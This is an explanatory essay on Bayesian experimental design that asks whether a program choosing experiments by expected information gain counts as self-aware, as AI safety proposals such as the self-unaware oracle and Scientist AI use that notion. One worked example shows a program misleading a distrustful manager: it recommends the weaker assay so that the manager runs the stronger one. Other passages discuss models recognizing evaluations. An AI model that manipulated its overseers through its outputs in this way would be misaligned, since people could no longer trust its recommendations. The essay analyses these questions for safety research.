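# Whether an experimenter that models its own uncertainty is already a self-modeling system

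## How a Bayesian experimenter chooses what to measure

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics for choosing experiments by calculation. The experimenter, who may be a person or a program, works out how each possible result would change its own probabilities for the hypotheses under study, and picks the experiment from which it expects to learn most. Some AI safety proposals call for scientific systems that lack knowledge of themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), for example, describes a "Scientist AI" with no built-in situational awareness, meaning no built-in knowledge of what it is or what circumstances it is in. If consulting one's own beliefs already counts as self-knowledge, a system of that kind could not choose its experiments in the Bayesian way.

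### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The experimenter wants to learn about an unknown, θ (theta). It may be a physical constant, a set of parameters in a model, or which of two theories is true. Before the experiment, the experimenter gives each possible value of θ a probability. These probabilities are the prior, p(θ), which Foster (2021) describes in *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design* as an explicit representation of the experimenter's initial beliefs.

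The design, d, is the experiment the experimenter chooses to run, including the test, the dose and the hour. Its result is y. The likelihood, p(y | θ, d), is the probability of result y given a value of θ and design d (the vertical bar means "given"). The experimenter usually assigns no probability to d because, as Foster explains, it controls the design directly. Changing d also leaves the prior unchanged, because the choice of experiment affects what the experimenter is likely to observe but not the value of θ.

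Once the result is in, Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probabilities for θ that take the data into account:

p(θ | y, d) = p(θ) × p(y | θ, d) / p(y | d)

The denominator, p(y | d), is the probability the experimenter gave this result before seeing it. The experimenter computes it by averaging the likelihood over the prior.

When there are only two hypotheses, odds are quicker to update than probabilities. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, works through an example of a noisy communication line that flips one bit in ten. If the odds start even, each 1 received multiplies the odds in favor of 1 by 0.9/0.1, or nine, and each 0 divides them by nine. A laboratory test that errs one time in ten changes the odds between two theories in the same way.

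### Entropy and expected information gain

To compare experiments, the experimenter needs a number for how uncertain a set of probabilities is. The usual choice is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his mathematical theory of communication:

H[p(θ)] = − Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

The sum is over the possible values of θ, and the entropy is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. The entropy is zero if one hypothesis has all the probability. For two hypotheses, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each has probability 0.5, and it is 0.469 bits when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

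The step from entropy to experiments came from the statistician Dennis Lindley. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived from Shannon's work a measure that also takes in what the experimenter knew beforehand, in the form of a prior. He applied it to design problems where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Methods for optimal design without priors already existed, as Loredo (2004), in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, points out, but the Bayesian approach gave many of them a common rationale. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, still refer to the quantity as Lindley's measure. Its more common name today is expected information gain, and Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define it in a form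 equivalent to this:

EIG(d) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ | y, d)]

The first term is the experimenter's present uncertainty about θ, which is the same for every design. H[p(θ | y, d)] is the uncertainty that would remain after result y. Since the experimenter does not yet know y, it averages over all possible results, written E_y, and weights each by p(y | d), its own forecast. It repeats the calculation for every available design and chooses the one with the largest gain.

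Averaging over possible results is unusual for a Bayesian. Someone analyzing existing data uses the result that occurred and ignores those that might have occurred instead. In their 1995 review, *Bayesian Experimental Design*, Chaloner and Verdinelli call design the only situation in which averaging over possible data makes sense within Bayesian theory. The data do not exist yet, so the experimenter treats them like any other unknown. It therefore computes the beliefs it would hold after each possible result.

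In the general theory, the experimenter may assign any utility to the outcome of an experiment, including its cost, and choose the design with the highest expected utility, so entropy is only one possible criterion. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, noted that scientists seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results, and showed that maximizing expected information is a special case of this general procedure. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) makes a similar connection using forecasts. After seeing the result, the experimenter revises its forecast for θ and receives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. The expected information gain is the average improvement in that score.

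### Two assays

Suppose an experimenter has two rival theories, A and B, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can run only one of two assays (laboratory tests). The strong assay comes out positive with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is. The weak assay comes out positive with probability 0.6 if A is true and 0.4 if B is.

The prior entropy is 1 bit. For the strong assay, the probability of a positive reading is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A positive reading would raise the probability of A to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and a negative reading would lower it to 0.1. In both cases the remaining entropy is

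−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits,

so the average is 0.469 as well and the expected gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The same steps for the weak assay lead to posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4, a remaining entropy of 0.971 bits and an expected gain of 0.029.

| | Strong assay | Weak assay |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive reading if A is true | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of a positive reading if B is true | 0.1 | 0.4 |
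| Probability of a positive reading overall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of A after a positive reading | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of A after a negative reading | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average remaining entropy (bits) | 0.469 | 0.971 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.531 | 0.029 |

The experimenter chooses the strong assay, whose expected gain is about eighteen times as large. Because repeated readings partly duplicate one another, at least nineteen independent runs of the weak assay would be needed to match one run of the strong assay.

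There is another way to reach the same figures. Rainforth and colleagues list several equivalent expressions for the gain, and one of them starts from the reading instead of the theories:

EIG(d) = H[p(y | d)] − E_θ H[p(y | θ, d)]

Before running the strong assay, the experimenter is completely unsure of the reading, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If it knew which theory was true, 0.469 bits would remain, because the assay errs one time in ten. The difference is again 0.531 bits. Foster interprets the remaining part as aleatoric uncertainty, which no knowledge of θ can remove, and the difference as epistemic uncertainty, which learning about θ can reduce. The two formulas always agree because both express the mutual information between θ and y, a symmetrical measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. But the second formula contains no posterior, so an experimenter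 using it would never work out what it would believe after a positive reading. It would only compare how well it can predict the reading now with how well it could if it knew which theory was true. This is a difficulty for anyone who sees self-knowledge in the first formula's imagined future beliefs, since the second gives the same number without them.

The expected gain under both formulas depends on the prior. An experimenter that already gives A a probability of 0.9 starts with only 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and its expected gain from the strong assay is 0.211 bits instead of 0.531. A positive reading would raise the probability of A to about 0.988. A negative reading would lower it to 0.5, leaving the experimenter more uncertain than before the test. A single result can do this even though the expected gain is never negative.

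In some cases the prior changes the size of the gains but not which experiment is better, and Lindley used his measure to compare some pairs of experiments without reference to any prior. The two assays are such a pair. Randomly reversing the strong assay's reading in 37.5 percent of runs would make it equivalent to the weak assay, so the weak one can't be more informative under any prior. For other pairs, the choice depends on the prior. For example, one assay might be positive half the time under A and never under B, and another half the time under B and never under A. At even odds the two are equally good. For an experimenter that gives A a probability of 0.9, the first has an expected gain of 0.093 bits and the second 0.186, so it should run the second. An experimenter that gives A a probability of 0.1 should run the first.

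### Real experiments

The arithmetic is short with two theories and two readings, but in most real problems θ and y have many possible values. Computing even one posterior can then be hard, and the formula requires one for every possible result. Rainforth and colleagues describe a common remedy, which uses the version of the formula without posteriors. The program draws a value of θ from the prior, simulates a result from it, and then draws a new batch of θ values to estimate the overall probability of that result. It repeats this many times and averages. With N simulated results and M new draws for each, the amount of computation grows as N times M, and for most problems the error shrinks slowly as computation increases.

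For a long time, this burden kept the method from being used much in practice. Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of almost no scientific experiment that had been formally designed this way before it was run. Foster lists later applications and proposals, including adaptive trials in psychology, choosing measurement settings for magnetic sensors, and scheduling observations of a star to determine its planet's orbit. Rainforth and colleagues still describe the method's adoption as modest. They also warn that the calculated gain is only as reliable as the model used to compute it. If the likelihood misdescribes the experiment, the experimenter may learn little from the design with the highest calculated gain.

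### What the calculation contains

Everything that enters the choice of the strong assay fits in one table.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value for the strong assay |
|---|---|---|
| θ | which theory is true | A or B |
| d | the assay to run | strong |
| y | the reading | positive or negative |
| p(θ) | prior | 0.5 for each theory |
| p(y = positive ∣ θ, d) | likelihood of a positive reading | 0.9 under A, 0.1 under B |
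| p(y ∣ d) | forecast of the reading | 0.5 for each reading |
| p(θ = A ∣ y, d) | posterior probability of A | 0.9 if positive, 0.1 if negative |
| H[p(θ)] | present uncertainty | 1 bit |
| H[p(θ ∣ y, d)] | uncertainty after a given reading | 0.469 bits for either reading |
| E_y H[p(θ ∣ y, d)] | average remaining uncertainty | 0.469 bits |
| EIG(d) | expected information gain | 0.531 bits |

Only θ, d and y are variables, in the sense of standing for things that could be different. θ concerns the theories, d ranges over assays, and y is an instrument reading. The other rows hold probabilities or numbers that follow from them. None of the variables refers to the experimenter or takes experimenters, computers or states of mind as values. According to Rainforth and colleagues, defining the gain requires at minimum a process that simulates θ and y together. A program can run such a process without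 having an entry for itself in its model.

But the 0.5 in the prior row is the experimenter's own degree of belief, not a measurement of the theories, one of which is true and the other false. The 0.9 in the posterior row is the belief the same experimenter would hold after a positive reading, and d, which is only an assay's label in the table, is what the experimenter is about to do. Replacing the prior with another experimenter's would change the gains, and with the second pair of assays it could also change the choice. So the prior, forecast, posterior and gain all describe the opinions of one particular reasoner, though the formula has no symbol for that reasoner.

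## What safety proposals exclude when they exclude self-knowledge

People who want to keep self-knowledge out of AI systems mean several things by the term, and whether the experimenter's calculation counts as self-knowledge depends on which meaning is used. One proposal is for a system with no concept of itself. Others are for systems that cannot tell whether people are testing them, that keep no goals from one question to the next, or that have only crude models of minds. A program that chooses between the strong and the weak assay could meet one of these requirements and violate another.

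### A world model without a "me"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It would learn by predicting hidden stretches of data, such as missing words on a web page, and so build a world model, an internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. Byrnes calls such a system self-unaware if its world model does not represent the system, any part of it or any of its consequences as "specially-flagged entities".

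This definition allows a system's world model to contain a good deal of information about the machine it runs on. Byrnes imagines an oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico. From news stories, its world model may come to include an AI project on that supercomputer, and later the project's source code and a forecast of its answers. The system is still self-unaware as long as nothing in the model marks the project as "me". It lacks self-locating knowledge, which is knowledge of which thing in the world one is, as opposed to a description that happens to fit oneself.

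In another of his illustrations, a self-unaware system may be consolidating its knowledge of anthropology, but its world model does not contain this fact.

People could not make requests of such a system, because it cannot represent a request as addressed to it. Instead, they would program it to search its model for the least improbable scenario in which someone cures cancer within ten years, then try the therapies combined in that scenario. If they next ran a search for an Alzheimer's cure, the system might output a scenario in which scientists in Mexico get the cure from their oracle. To avoid this circular answer, Byrnes suggests specifying that the cure come from a group with no access to AI oracles.

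As a contrasting case, Byrnes gives a traditional reinforcement-learning agent, a program that tries actions, receives rewards and learns which actions lead to reward. He counts it as self-aware because its models include a special concept of "its own actions". An experiment designer also chooses among actions, so the example bears directly on it. But Byrnes labeled the post preliminary brainstorming, and he later withdrew one of his examples of self-unawareness, a program that takes its inputs, computes deterministically and stops. His definition is too tentative to settle a borderline case.

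### Models of people

Other researchers worry about what an AI system knows about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) warn against building advanced AI around models of what people prefer or approve of. They imagine an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city, with people checking the plan before anyone builds it. If the system has a model of human approval, its plan may look good because it suits the reviewers, so a good-looking plan is weaker evidence that the network would work than it would be if the system had no such model. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as human models making audits less independent.

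Kumar and Garrabrant also expect programming errors to do more harm in a system with detailed information about people, since the system could use that information to learn which mistakes its overseers make. A detailed enough model of a person might have experiences that matter morally. And a system that predicts goal-seeking people might end up containing a goal-seeking subsystem, although they think human models add only a little to that risk.

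Kumar and Garrabrant make no proposal about a system's model of itself, and their reasons do not easily apply to one. A program could hold a full description of its own processors and memory without knowing any psychology, and the description would not help it please a reviewer.

An entry on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, does mention both. It describes a "behaviorist genie", where "genie" means an AI that carries out orders. This AI would understand materials and machines very well but represent minds only through an approved class of simplified models, a little like the behaviorist psychologists who avoided talk of inner mental life. The restriction applies to human minds "or possibly its own mind", and it limits how detailed a model may be without forbidding models altogether. The reasons include manipulation of programmers and the moral status of simulated minds, as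 they do for Kumar and Garrabrant. The entry adds that an AI with a poor grasp of AI minds would find it harder to improve itself and would be less likely to model hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. The self-improvement reason applies most directly to a self-model.

Under STEM AI, a proposal from 2020, developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure that it considers nothing else. The main purpose is again to keep the system from modeling people well enough to trick them. The system's own situation is excluded only because it isn't part of the training material. Since a computer running a learning program is itself an engineering subject, broad enough training material could include a description of the system being trained.

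The behaviorist genie and STEM AI are both forms of domain-restricted AI, which would be capable in chosen subjects but lack knowledge its designers consider dangerous.

### Situational awareness

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system designed to have no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals that could drive actions or long-term plans.

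A system's situational awareness includes knowing what it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), following an earlier definition by Laine and colleagues, adds the ability to act on this knowledge. One simple test is to tell a system to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. To reply correctly, the system has to apply the general description "AI" to itself.

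*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides the concept into five levels:

1. The system identifies itself as an AI or a language model.
2. It tells operating contexts apart, for example evaluation and deployment.
3. It has knowledge of its own training and design constraints.
4. It reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future, such as whether developers will modify it.
5. It predicts its own behavior, models the limits of its reasoning and considers what it would do in other circumstances.

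The paper locates the critical safety concern at levels four and five.

Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge current systems have. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews studies from 2024 and 2025 and rates the evidence as conflicted. In some of these studies, models recognized evaluations or described their own training. But a model may recognize a public benchmark because it memorized the questions, and it may describe its own behavior with a stock phrase. Its answers alone do not show whether it has self-knowledge. A two-assay designer is easier to judge because everything it represents fits in one short table.

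*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats situational awareness as the product of several abilities. The system has to observe its place in the world, keep a lasting state that holds its direction, and have enough memory and reasoning to combine the two. Scientist AI would have no lasting state. A fresh instance would answer each query from that query alone, and identical queries would get the same answer. The main reason for this design is to prevent the system from having goals, because a system that prefers one outcome to another has to store that preference to pursue it.

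The question itself could still give the system information about itself. If the wording mentions the AI, a hidden agent inside it could use that to reconstruct its situation. The paper therefore advises leaving the AI out of the query. If the query has to mention the AI, it can stipulate that the AI has no contact with the rest of the world, or that someone deletes the answer at once. For an election, the AI would then estimate who wins if nobody reads its forecast, so the estimate could not depend on the forecast's effect on voters. For experiments, the paper recommends treating the AI's computations as external to the hypothetical world, because otherwise the AI might propose to gain information by tampering with the data source.

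In the same design, Scientist AI selects experiments by how much they should reduce uncertainty about its theories, and humans carry them out. So by this paper's standard, calculating expected information gain is not in itself situational awareness.

### Planning through an output

Most of these exclusions share a rationale, which Byrnes gives in the discussion under his post. To bring something about through its outputs, a system needs knowledge about itself, for instance that it has just written a 1 into a certain register of the computer, and knowledge about consequences, for instance that programmers look at the register and change what they do. A system with both can search for the output that makes people act as its goal requires. If either is missing, it cannot work out how its output leads to the effect, so it cannot choose the output to produce that effect.

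Byrnes would remove the system's self-knowledge but keep its knowledge of consequences. A commenter had suggested the opposite, scrubbing the data of everything the system had influenced, but both agreed that scrubbing would be very hard. The commenter had once worked at an advertising-data company whose anonymized records met the legal standard, but staff later found that they could still narrow a customer's identity to about three people.

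The warnings about human models fit this rationale too, although Kumar and Garrabrant do not put it in these terms. An oracle's text affects the world mainly through its readers. A system with no knowledge of human psychology could have a complete description of itself and still be unable to work out what a given sentence would make a reader do. The 2025 Scientist AI design removes some of the AI's knowledge of itself by leaving it out of the query, and some of its knowledge of consequences by stipulating that nobody uses the answer.

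Byrnes distinguishes a system that acts because it foresees a good result from one that stumbles on a helpful action and repeats it, as a population of bacteria does under natural selection. Self-unawareness would prevent only the foresight. The commenter imagined a program that only tries to fill memory with zeros. By luck it finds a security hole, reaches the network and starts flooding other computers with traffic because their replies contain many zeros. Byrnes considers such behavior much easier to control than planning. Neither he nor the commenter had experiments to support his view, and another commenter doubted that anyone knows how to build a self-unaware system.

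A later version of Scientist AI drops part of the exclusion. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that may forecast the effects of its own deployed outputs. They aim to make it safe through consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a candidate model for what its deployed outputs bring about. If they are right, a system could know about its outputs and their effects and still be safe, because training gave it no incentive to use that knowledge for a goal.

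### Five tests

The table restates the exclusions as tests of what a system represents or stores, and gives the result for the two-assay designer.

| Test | A system fails if | Main source of the test | Two-assay designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | its world model marks one thing as the system itself | Self-unaware oracle | Passes |
| Action | its world model marks some events as the system's own acts or their effects | Self-unaware oracle | Disputed |
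| Circumstances | it represents whether it is in training, under test or in use | Scientist AI (2025) | Passes |
| State | it carries goals or a record of its situation from one query to the next | Scientist AI (2025) | Passes for a single choice |
| People | it has detailed models of human minds | Warnings about human models, behaviorist genie, STEM AI | Passes |

The genie's possible limit on modeling its own mind differs slightly from the entity test. Byrnes would accept a detailed description of the machine that nothing marks as "me", but that description might exceed the limit in the Arbital entry. The two-assay designer easily meets both standards, because the most it holds about any mind is a handful of probabilities for two theories.

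The program passes the entity test because none of its three variables refers to the designer. It passes the circumstances test because no variable records whether the laboratory is using it for real or testing it on made-up readings. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who set them. Similarly, the 0.9 could contain some information about people, since the assay's error rate may partly reflect technicians' mistakes, but one error rate is far too little to manipulate anyone with.

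The result of the state test depends on how often the designer runs. For a single choice, it takes in a prior and some likelihoods, returns a ranking and stops. In an adaptive design, where each choice depends on earlier results, the posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that feeding a system's own outputs and new observations back into its next query is a way to turn it into an agent. A record such as "strong assay, positive" contains both an output and an observation, since the system recommended the assay and the laboratory observed the reading. Yet the paper's own research cycle adds each result to the data before selecting another experiment. The two passages are consistent if the record enters as an ordinary observation, with no goal attached. That is the case for the two assays. After a positive reading, the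 designer gives theory A a probability of 0.9. That probability is a belief about chemistry, and it would be the same if another laboratory had sent in the reading.

The designer does have a criterion, the largest expected gain, but the paper defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another. The designer has no preference between theory A and theory B. At even odds, it also has none between a positive and a negative result from the strong assay, since both leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty. At most, its criterion is a preference about which assay someone runs.

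### Whether the design is the designer's own act

The action test is the hardest for the designer because of d, the assay it is choosing. If a reinforcement-learning agent is self-aware because it represents its own actions, d looks like the same kind of representation. The designer also assigns probabilities to θ and y but not to d, which one could take as a special flag on d.

Another comment under Byrnes's post strengthens this suspicion. The commenter defines an agent as something with available actions, a world model that includes a free parameter for those actions, and a criterion that selects an action by its predicted consequences. Under this definition, whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on whether it stores the sentence "I am running on this specific computer." A system that chooses its text by predicted consequences is an agent even without that sentence. In the assay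 calculation, d is a free parameter and expected gain is a criterion based on predictions.

A good reply is that the program only ranks assays, and the ranking does not depend on who acts on it. A laboratory manager might look at the two gains, 0.531 and 0.029 bits, and decide which assay to run. A robot might automatically run the top-ranked assay, or a statistics class might work through the same figures for a laboratory that closed years ago. The program uses the same model and does the same arithmetic in all three cases, so d cannot contain the information that running the assay is the program's own act. It only means "if someone runs this assay". It has no probability because the calculation compares what would follow from each assay and does not forecast which one will be run.

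To fail the action test clearly, the designer would need a variable for its own output. Call it o, the name of the assay that the program prints as its recommendation. With o in its model, the program could compare printing "strong" with printing "weak" by what the manager would do next. Now suppose the manager distrusts the program and, four times in five, runs the assay it did not recommend. The expected gains, in bits, are

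printing "strong": 0.2 × 0.531 + 0.8 × 0.029 = 0.129

printing "weak": 0.8 × 0.531 + 0.2 × 0.029 = 0.431

A program that chose o by expected gain would recommend the worse assay to get the manager to run the better one. The ordinary designer has only d, so it prints "strong" whatever the manager is like.

The program with o plans through its output in just the way these proposals are meant to prevent, using a very crude model of one person. Adding o takes one more variable and a few probabilities. Engineers might add it to make the recommendations more useful, without thinking they were giving the program self-knowledge.

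Byrnes distinguishes "Algorithm Land", the abstract objects inside a program such as variables and functions, from the physical world of transistors and people. This distinction partly supports the reply. A chess program plans ahead, but every step of its plan is a move in an abstract game. Byrnes argues that planning through the physical world requires a world model and the knowledge that things in the program are related to things outside it. The assay designer is closer to the physical world than a chess program is, because y is the reading of a real instrument and the likelihood describes how that instrument behaves. But its model starts when an assay is run and contains nothing about how a printed ranking leads to work at the laboratory bench.

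The reply also casts doubt on Byrnes's reinforcement-learning example. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, can learn the value of moves from a log of another player's games. The action variable then means "if a player makes this move", which is very close to what d means. If that meaning exempts the assay designer from the definition, it also exempts some reinforcement-learning agents, and the example was too sweeping. If it does not, the definition applies to almost any program that compares options, including a route planner. Exempting them all seems better, because Byrnes wants to rule out manipulation, and comparing options does not by itself connect an output to its effects.

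### Ranking topics by ignorance

The anthropology example raises a separate difficulty. A self-unaware system is supposed to have no representation even of the fact that it is working on anthropology, but an experiment designer can select its subject by comparing its own uncertainties. It might have one open question in anthropology, where it is at even odds between two answers, and another in chemistry, where it gives one answer a probability of 0.9. For each question it has a test that errs one time in ten. The expected information gain is 0.531 bits for the anthropology test and 0.211 bits for the chemistry test, so it chooses the anthropology test. Because the tests are equally reliable, the choice depends only on the designer's greater uncertainty about the anthropology question.

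*AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, would class the designer's modeling of its own uncertainty as self-awareness, which covers knowing what one does and does not know. It puts judging whether one is in deployment or evaluation under situational awareness. By this scheme the designer has a little self-awareness and no situational awareness. The nearest match among the five levels in *The Reasoning Trap* is the fifth, which includes modeling the limits of one's reasoning. The designer would have part of the fifth level without the first, since it cannot identify itself as an AI. The paper calls its levels progressive, but a program this simple does not have to reach them in order.

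Byrnes's proposal allows a ranking of this kind. He expects that a self-unaware system may need a hand-built mechanism to direct "attention" to the parts of the world that need a more accurate model. He would also keep information about how the system builds its world model strictly separate from the world model itself. Such a mechanism could compute the system's two uncertainties, 1 bit and 0.469 bits, and use them to select a test, while the world model still contained only anthropology and chemistry. The system would stop being self-unaware in his sense if its world model came to include the statement "this system is unsure about anthropology", because the system could then combine that statement with a news story about an AI project in Mexico.

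## Whether being uncertain requires representing oneself

An experiment designer that picks the anthropology test because it is less sure about anthropology uses its own uncertainty, but it doesn't necessarily represent that uncertainty. A person can take an umbrella because it looks like it might rain without thinking "I am unsure whether it will rain". Much of the case for calling an experiment designer a self-modeler depends on treating using uncertainty and representing it as the same thing.

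### Having a degree of belief

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, distinguish being uncertain from representing oneself as uncertain. "The left-hand line is longer" is a first-order thought because it is about a line, while "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is a higher-order thought because it is about a state of mind. A person can hold the first thought with more or less confidence, and that confidence affects what they do, but the thought is still only about the line. First-order uncertainty is uncertainty that guides behavior in this way although the thinker does not represent it as its own.

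In the two-assay designer, the 0.5 is the probability the program gives to theory A. To represent its own uncertainty, the program would need another variable, b, for "the probability this program gives to A", with possible values such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. It could then gather evidence about b, and its estimate of b could be wrong. The ordinary designer can't be wrong about its prior in this way, because it doesn't estimate that prior. Its 0.5 may still be a poor guide to which theory is true.

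Carruthers and Williams allow for less demanding kinds of self-representation. An animal might track its own mental states in a way that resembles perception and needs no concepts. Or it might think about a mental state without recognizing it as one, just as a person who thinks "that might be dangerous" about a shape in the forest may be thinking about a bear without recognizing it as a bear. In both cases, something in the mind still has to represent the state.

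### The argument that the designer models itself

The argument has four steps:

1. The designer represents its present state of belief.
2. It represents how that state would change after each possible result.
3. It acts on both representations when it chooses an assay.
4. A system that does all this has a model of itself.

If every step of the argument is true, Bayesian experiment design always includes an epistemic self-model, which is a system's representation of what it believes and how evidence would change those beliefs. The original formula for expected information gain seems to support the argument, because it subtracts the average uncertainty after the experiment from the uncertainty before it.

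### The same gain without later beliefs

The other formula for the gain, EIG(d) = H[p(y | d)] − E_θ H[p(y | θ, d)], contains no later beliefs. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, built a method on it for active learning, in which a program chooses the data it will learn from. One reason was that it requires less computation. To choose among 1,000 compounds, each of which may test positive or negative, a program using the original formula has to work out 2,000 posteriors. With the predictive formula, it needs only the posterior it already has from earlier data.

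Houlsby and colleagues also applied the method to a model in which the unknown is a whole function, with infinitely many parameters. The original formula is poorly defined here because it requires the entropy of beliefs about all those parameters. The predictive formula requires only the entropy of a label with two possible values, which is easy to compute.

At even odds, both formulas give the strong assay a gain of 0.531 bits, but several of the numbers coincide, which makes some of the steps hard to see. A designer that gives A a probability of 0.9 forecasts a positive reading with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The entropy of that forecast is 0.680 bits, and subtracting 0.469 leaves 0.211, the same gain as calculated from the posteriors.

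The two methods agree because of Bayes' rule, which one can rearrange as

p(θ | y, d) / p(θ) = p(y | θ, d) / p(y | d)

The left side is the factor by which a result would raise or lower the probability of a theory. The right side is the probability of the result under that theory, divided by the program's overall probability for it. Rainforth and colleagues write the gain as the average logarithm of either ratio. The table calculates the gain for the designer that gives A a probability of 0.9.

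| True theory and reading | Probability of this case | New belief ÷ old belief | Theory's prediction ÷ overall forecast | Probability × log₂ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 0.81 | 0.988 / 0.9 = 1.098 | 0.9 / 0.82 = 1.098 | 0.1088 |
| A, negative | 0.09 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 | 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.556 | −0.0763 |
| B, positive | 0.01 | 0.0122 / 0.1 = 0.122 | 0.1 / 0.82 = 0.122 | −0.0304 |
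| B, negative | 0.09 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 0.9 / 0.18 = 5 | 0.2090 |

The last column adds up to 0.211 bits. A program can calculate the entries in that column from the third column, by working out what it would come to believe, or from the fourth, by working out only how well each theory predicts the reading.

In Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, the method of Houlsby and colleagues, the best experiment is one whose result the program cannot predict, although each hypothesis by itself predicts it confidently. Both conditions matter, as a broken assay that gives random readings shows. The program is completely unsure of the reading, but it would be just as unsure if it knew which theory was true, so the information gain is zero. An older rule, maximum entropy sampling, leaves out the second condition, and Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which a rule of that kind keeps selecting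 cases where the observation itself is noisy. A good designer therefore has to distinguish its own ignorance from noise in the instrument. The program can do this without self-knowledge, by comparing the predictions of the different hypotheses.

So the second step of the argument is false of some design programs, since a program can choose experiments by expected gain without representing how its beliefs would change. Some design programs never compute a posterior. The first step is harder to dismiss, because the predictive formula still averages over the program's present beliefs.

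*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) describes how a program can take this average when there are only a few possible readings. The program draws values of θ from its current distribution, calculates the probability of each reading under each draw, and averages the results. If theories A and B have even odds, 1,000 draws would produce each about 500 times. The program might not store the number 0.5 anywhere. Its even odds could be just a tendency to draw A half the time, like a coin's tendency to land heads. The first step can safely claim only that the program has uncertainty and uses it.

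### Whether the method of calculation matters

An obvious objection to relying on the predictive formula is that its result is still knowledge about the designer. A shopkeeper can find the day's takings by counting the cash in the till or by adding up the receipts. She doesn't have to think about the till to add up the receipts, but she can learn from the total what the till should contain. Similarly, 0.531 bits is a prediction of how far the designer's own uncertainty will fall on average, whichever formula the designer used to calculate it.

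The number carries information about the designer. A bathroom scale's reading also carries information about the scale, such as how far its spring has bent, but we don't credit the scale with self-knowledge. The shopkeeper knows something about her till because she can connect the total with the till and act on the connection, perhaps by looking for a thief when the two don't match. A designer would have to connect its 0.531 with itself in a similar way. For example, it could use the number to answer how sure it will be tomorrow, or to notice that it has learned less than it expected. The predictive formula doesn't give it that ability.

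Even a program that computes posteriors is not much closer to representing itself. The 0.9 it computes for a positive reading is the probability of A given that the reading is positive. It is also a forecast of the program's own belief only if we assume that the program will see the reading and update correctly.

Houlsby and colleagues discuss a case where that assumption matters. Many programs cannot store an exact posterior, so they keep an approximation. An earlier method, the informative vector machine, scores a data point by the difference between the program's present approximation and the approximation it would store next. Their own method compares the present approximation with its exact update, and never computes what the program would store. Both methods have the same objective, but only the informative vector machine predicts the beliefs the program would end up with. The claim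 that a designer represents its later beliefs is most plausible for programs that make this prediction.

### A colleague's probabilities

A thought experiment tests whether a design program treats its prior as its own. Suppose someone replaces the prior with a colleague's probabilities for the two theories, which are also 0.5 each. The program computes the same gains as before, 0.531 and 0.029 bits, and still recommends the strong assay.

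By itself this proves little, because identical inputs lead to identical outputs in any program, including one with an elaborate self-model. Changing the name attached to an entry is more revealing. Suppose a different program stores three statements: it gives A a probability of 0.5, the colleague gives A a probability of 0.5, and only the colleague will see tomorrow's reading from the strong assay. This program predicts that the colleague's uncertainty will fall by 0.531 bits on average and that its own will stay the same. If someone replaces the colleague's name with the program's in the third statement, the predictions swap, whereas the ordinary designer's entries have no names to change.

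People who use the recommendation still need to know whose probabilities it is based on. If the colleague has already seen a positive reading and raised their probability to 0.9, a designer using the colleague's file will compute a gain of 0.211 bits for the strong assay. That figure is correct for the colleague but wrong for anyone still at even odds, and nothing in the program would reveal the mistake.

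### One program plans and another learns

The second thought experiment divides the work between two programs. Planner has a copy of Learner's prior and chooses the assay that should reduce Learner's uncertainty most. Learner receives the readings and updates by Bayes' rule, but chooses nothing. Planner represents Learner's beliefs and how they would change, while Learner has no representation of its own beliefs. Neither program models itself, yet the laboratory runs the same assays as it would if one program did both jobs.

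If the two programs ran on one machine, the machine as a whole would contain a representation of what it believes. Planner's copy of the prior would stand for beliefs stored elsewhere in the machine, and it could be out of date. The machine would therefore have an epistemic self-model by the definition given above, even if nothing in it represented the two programs as belonging together.

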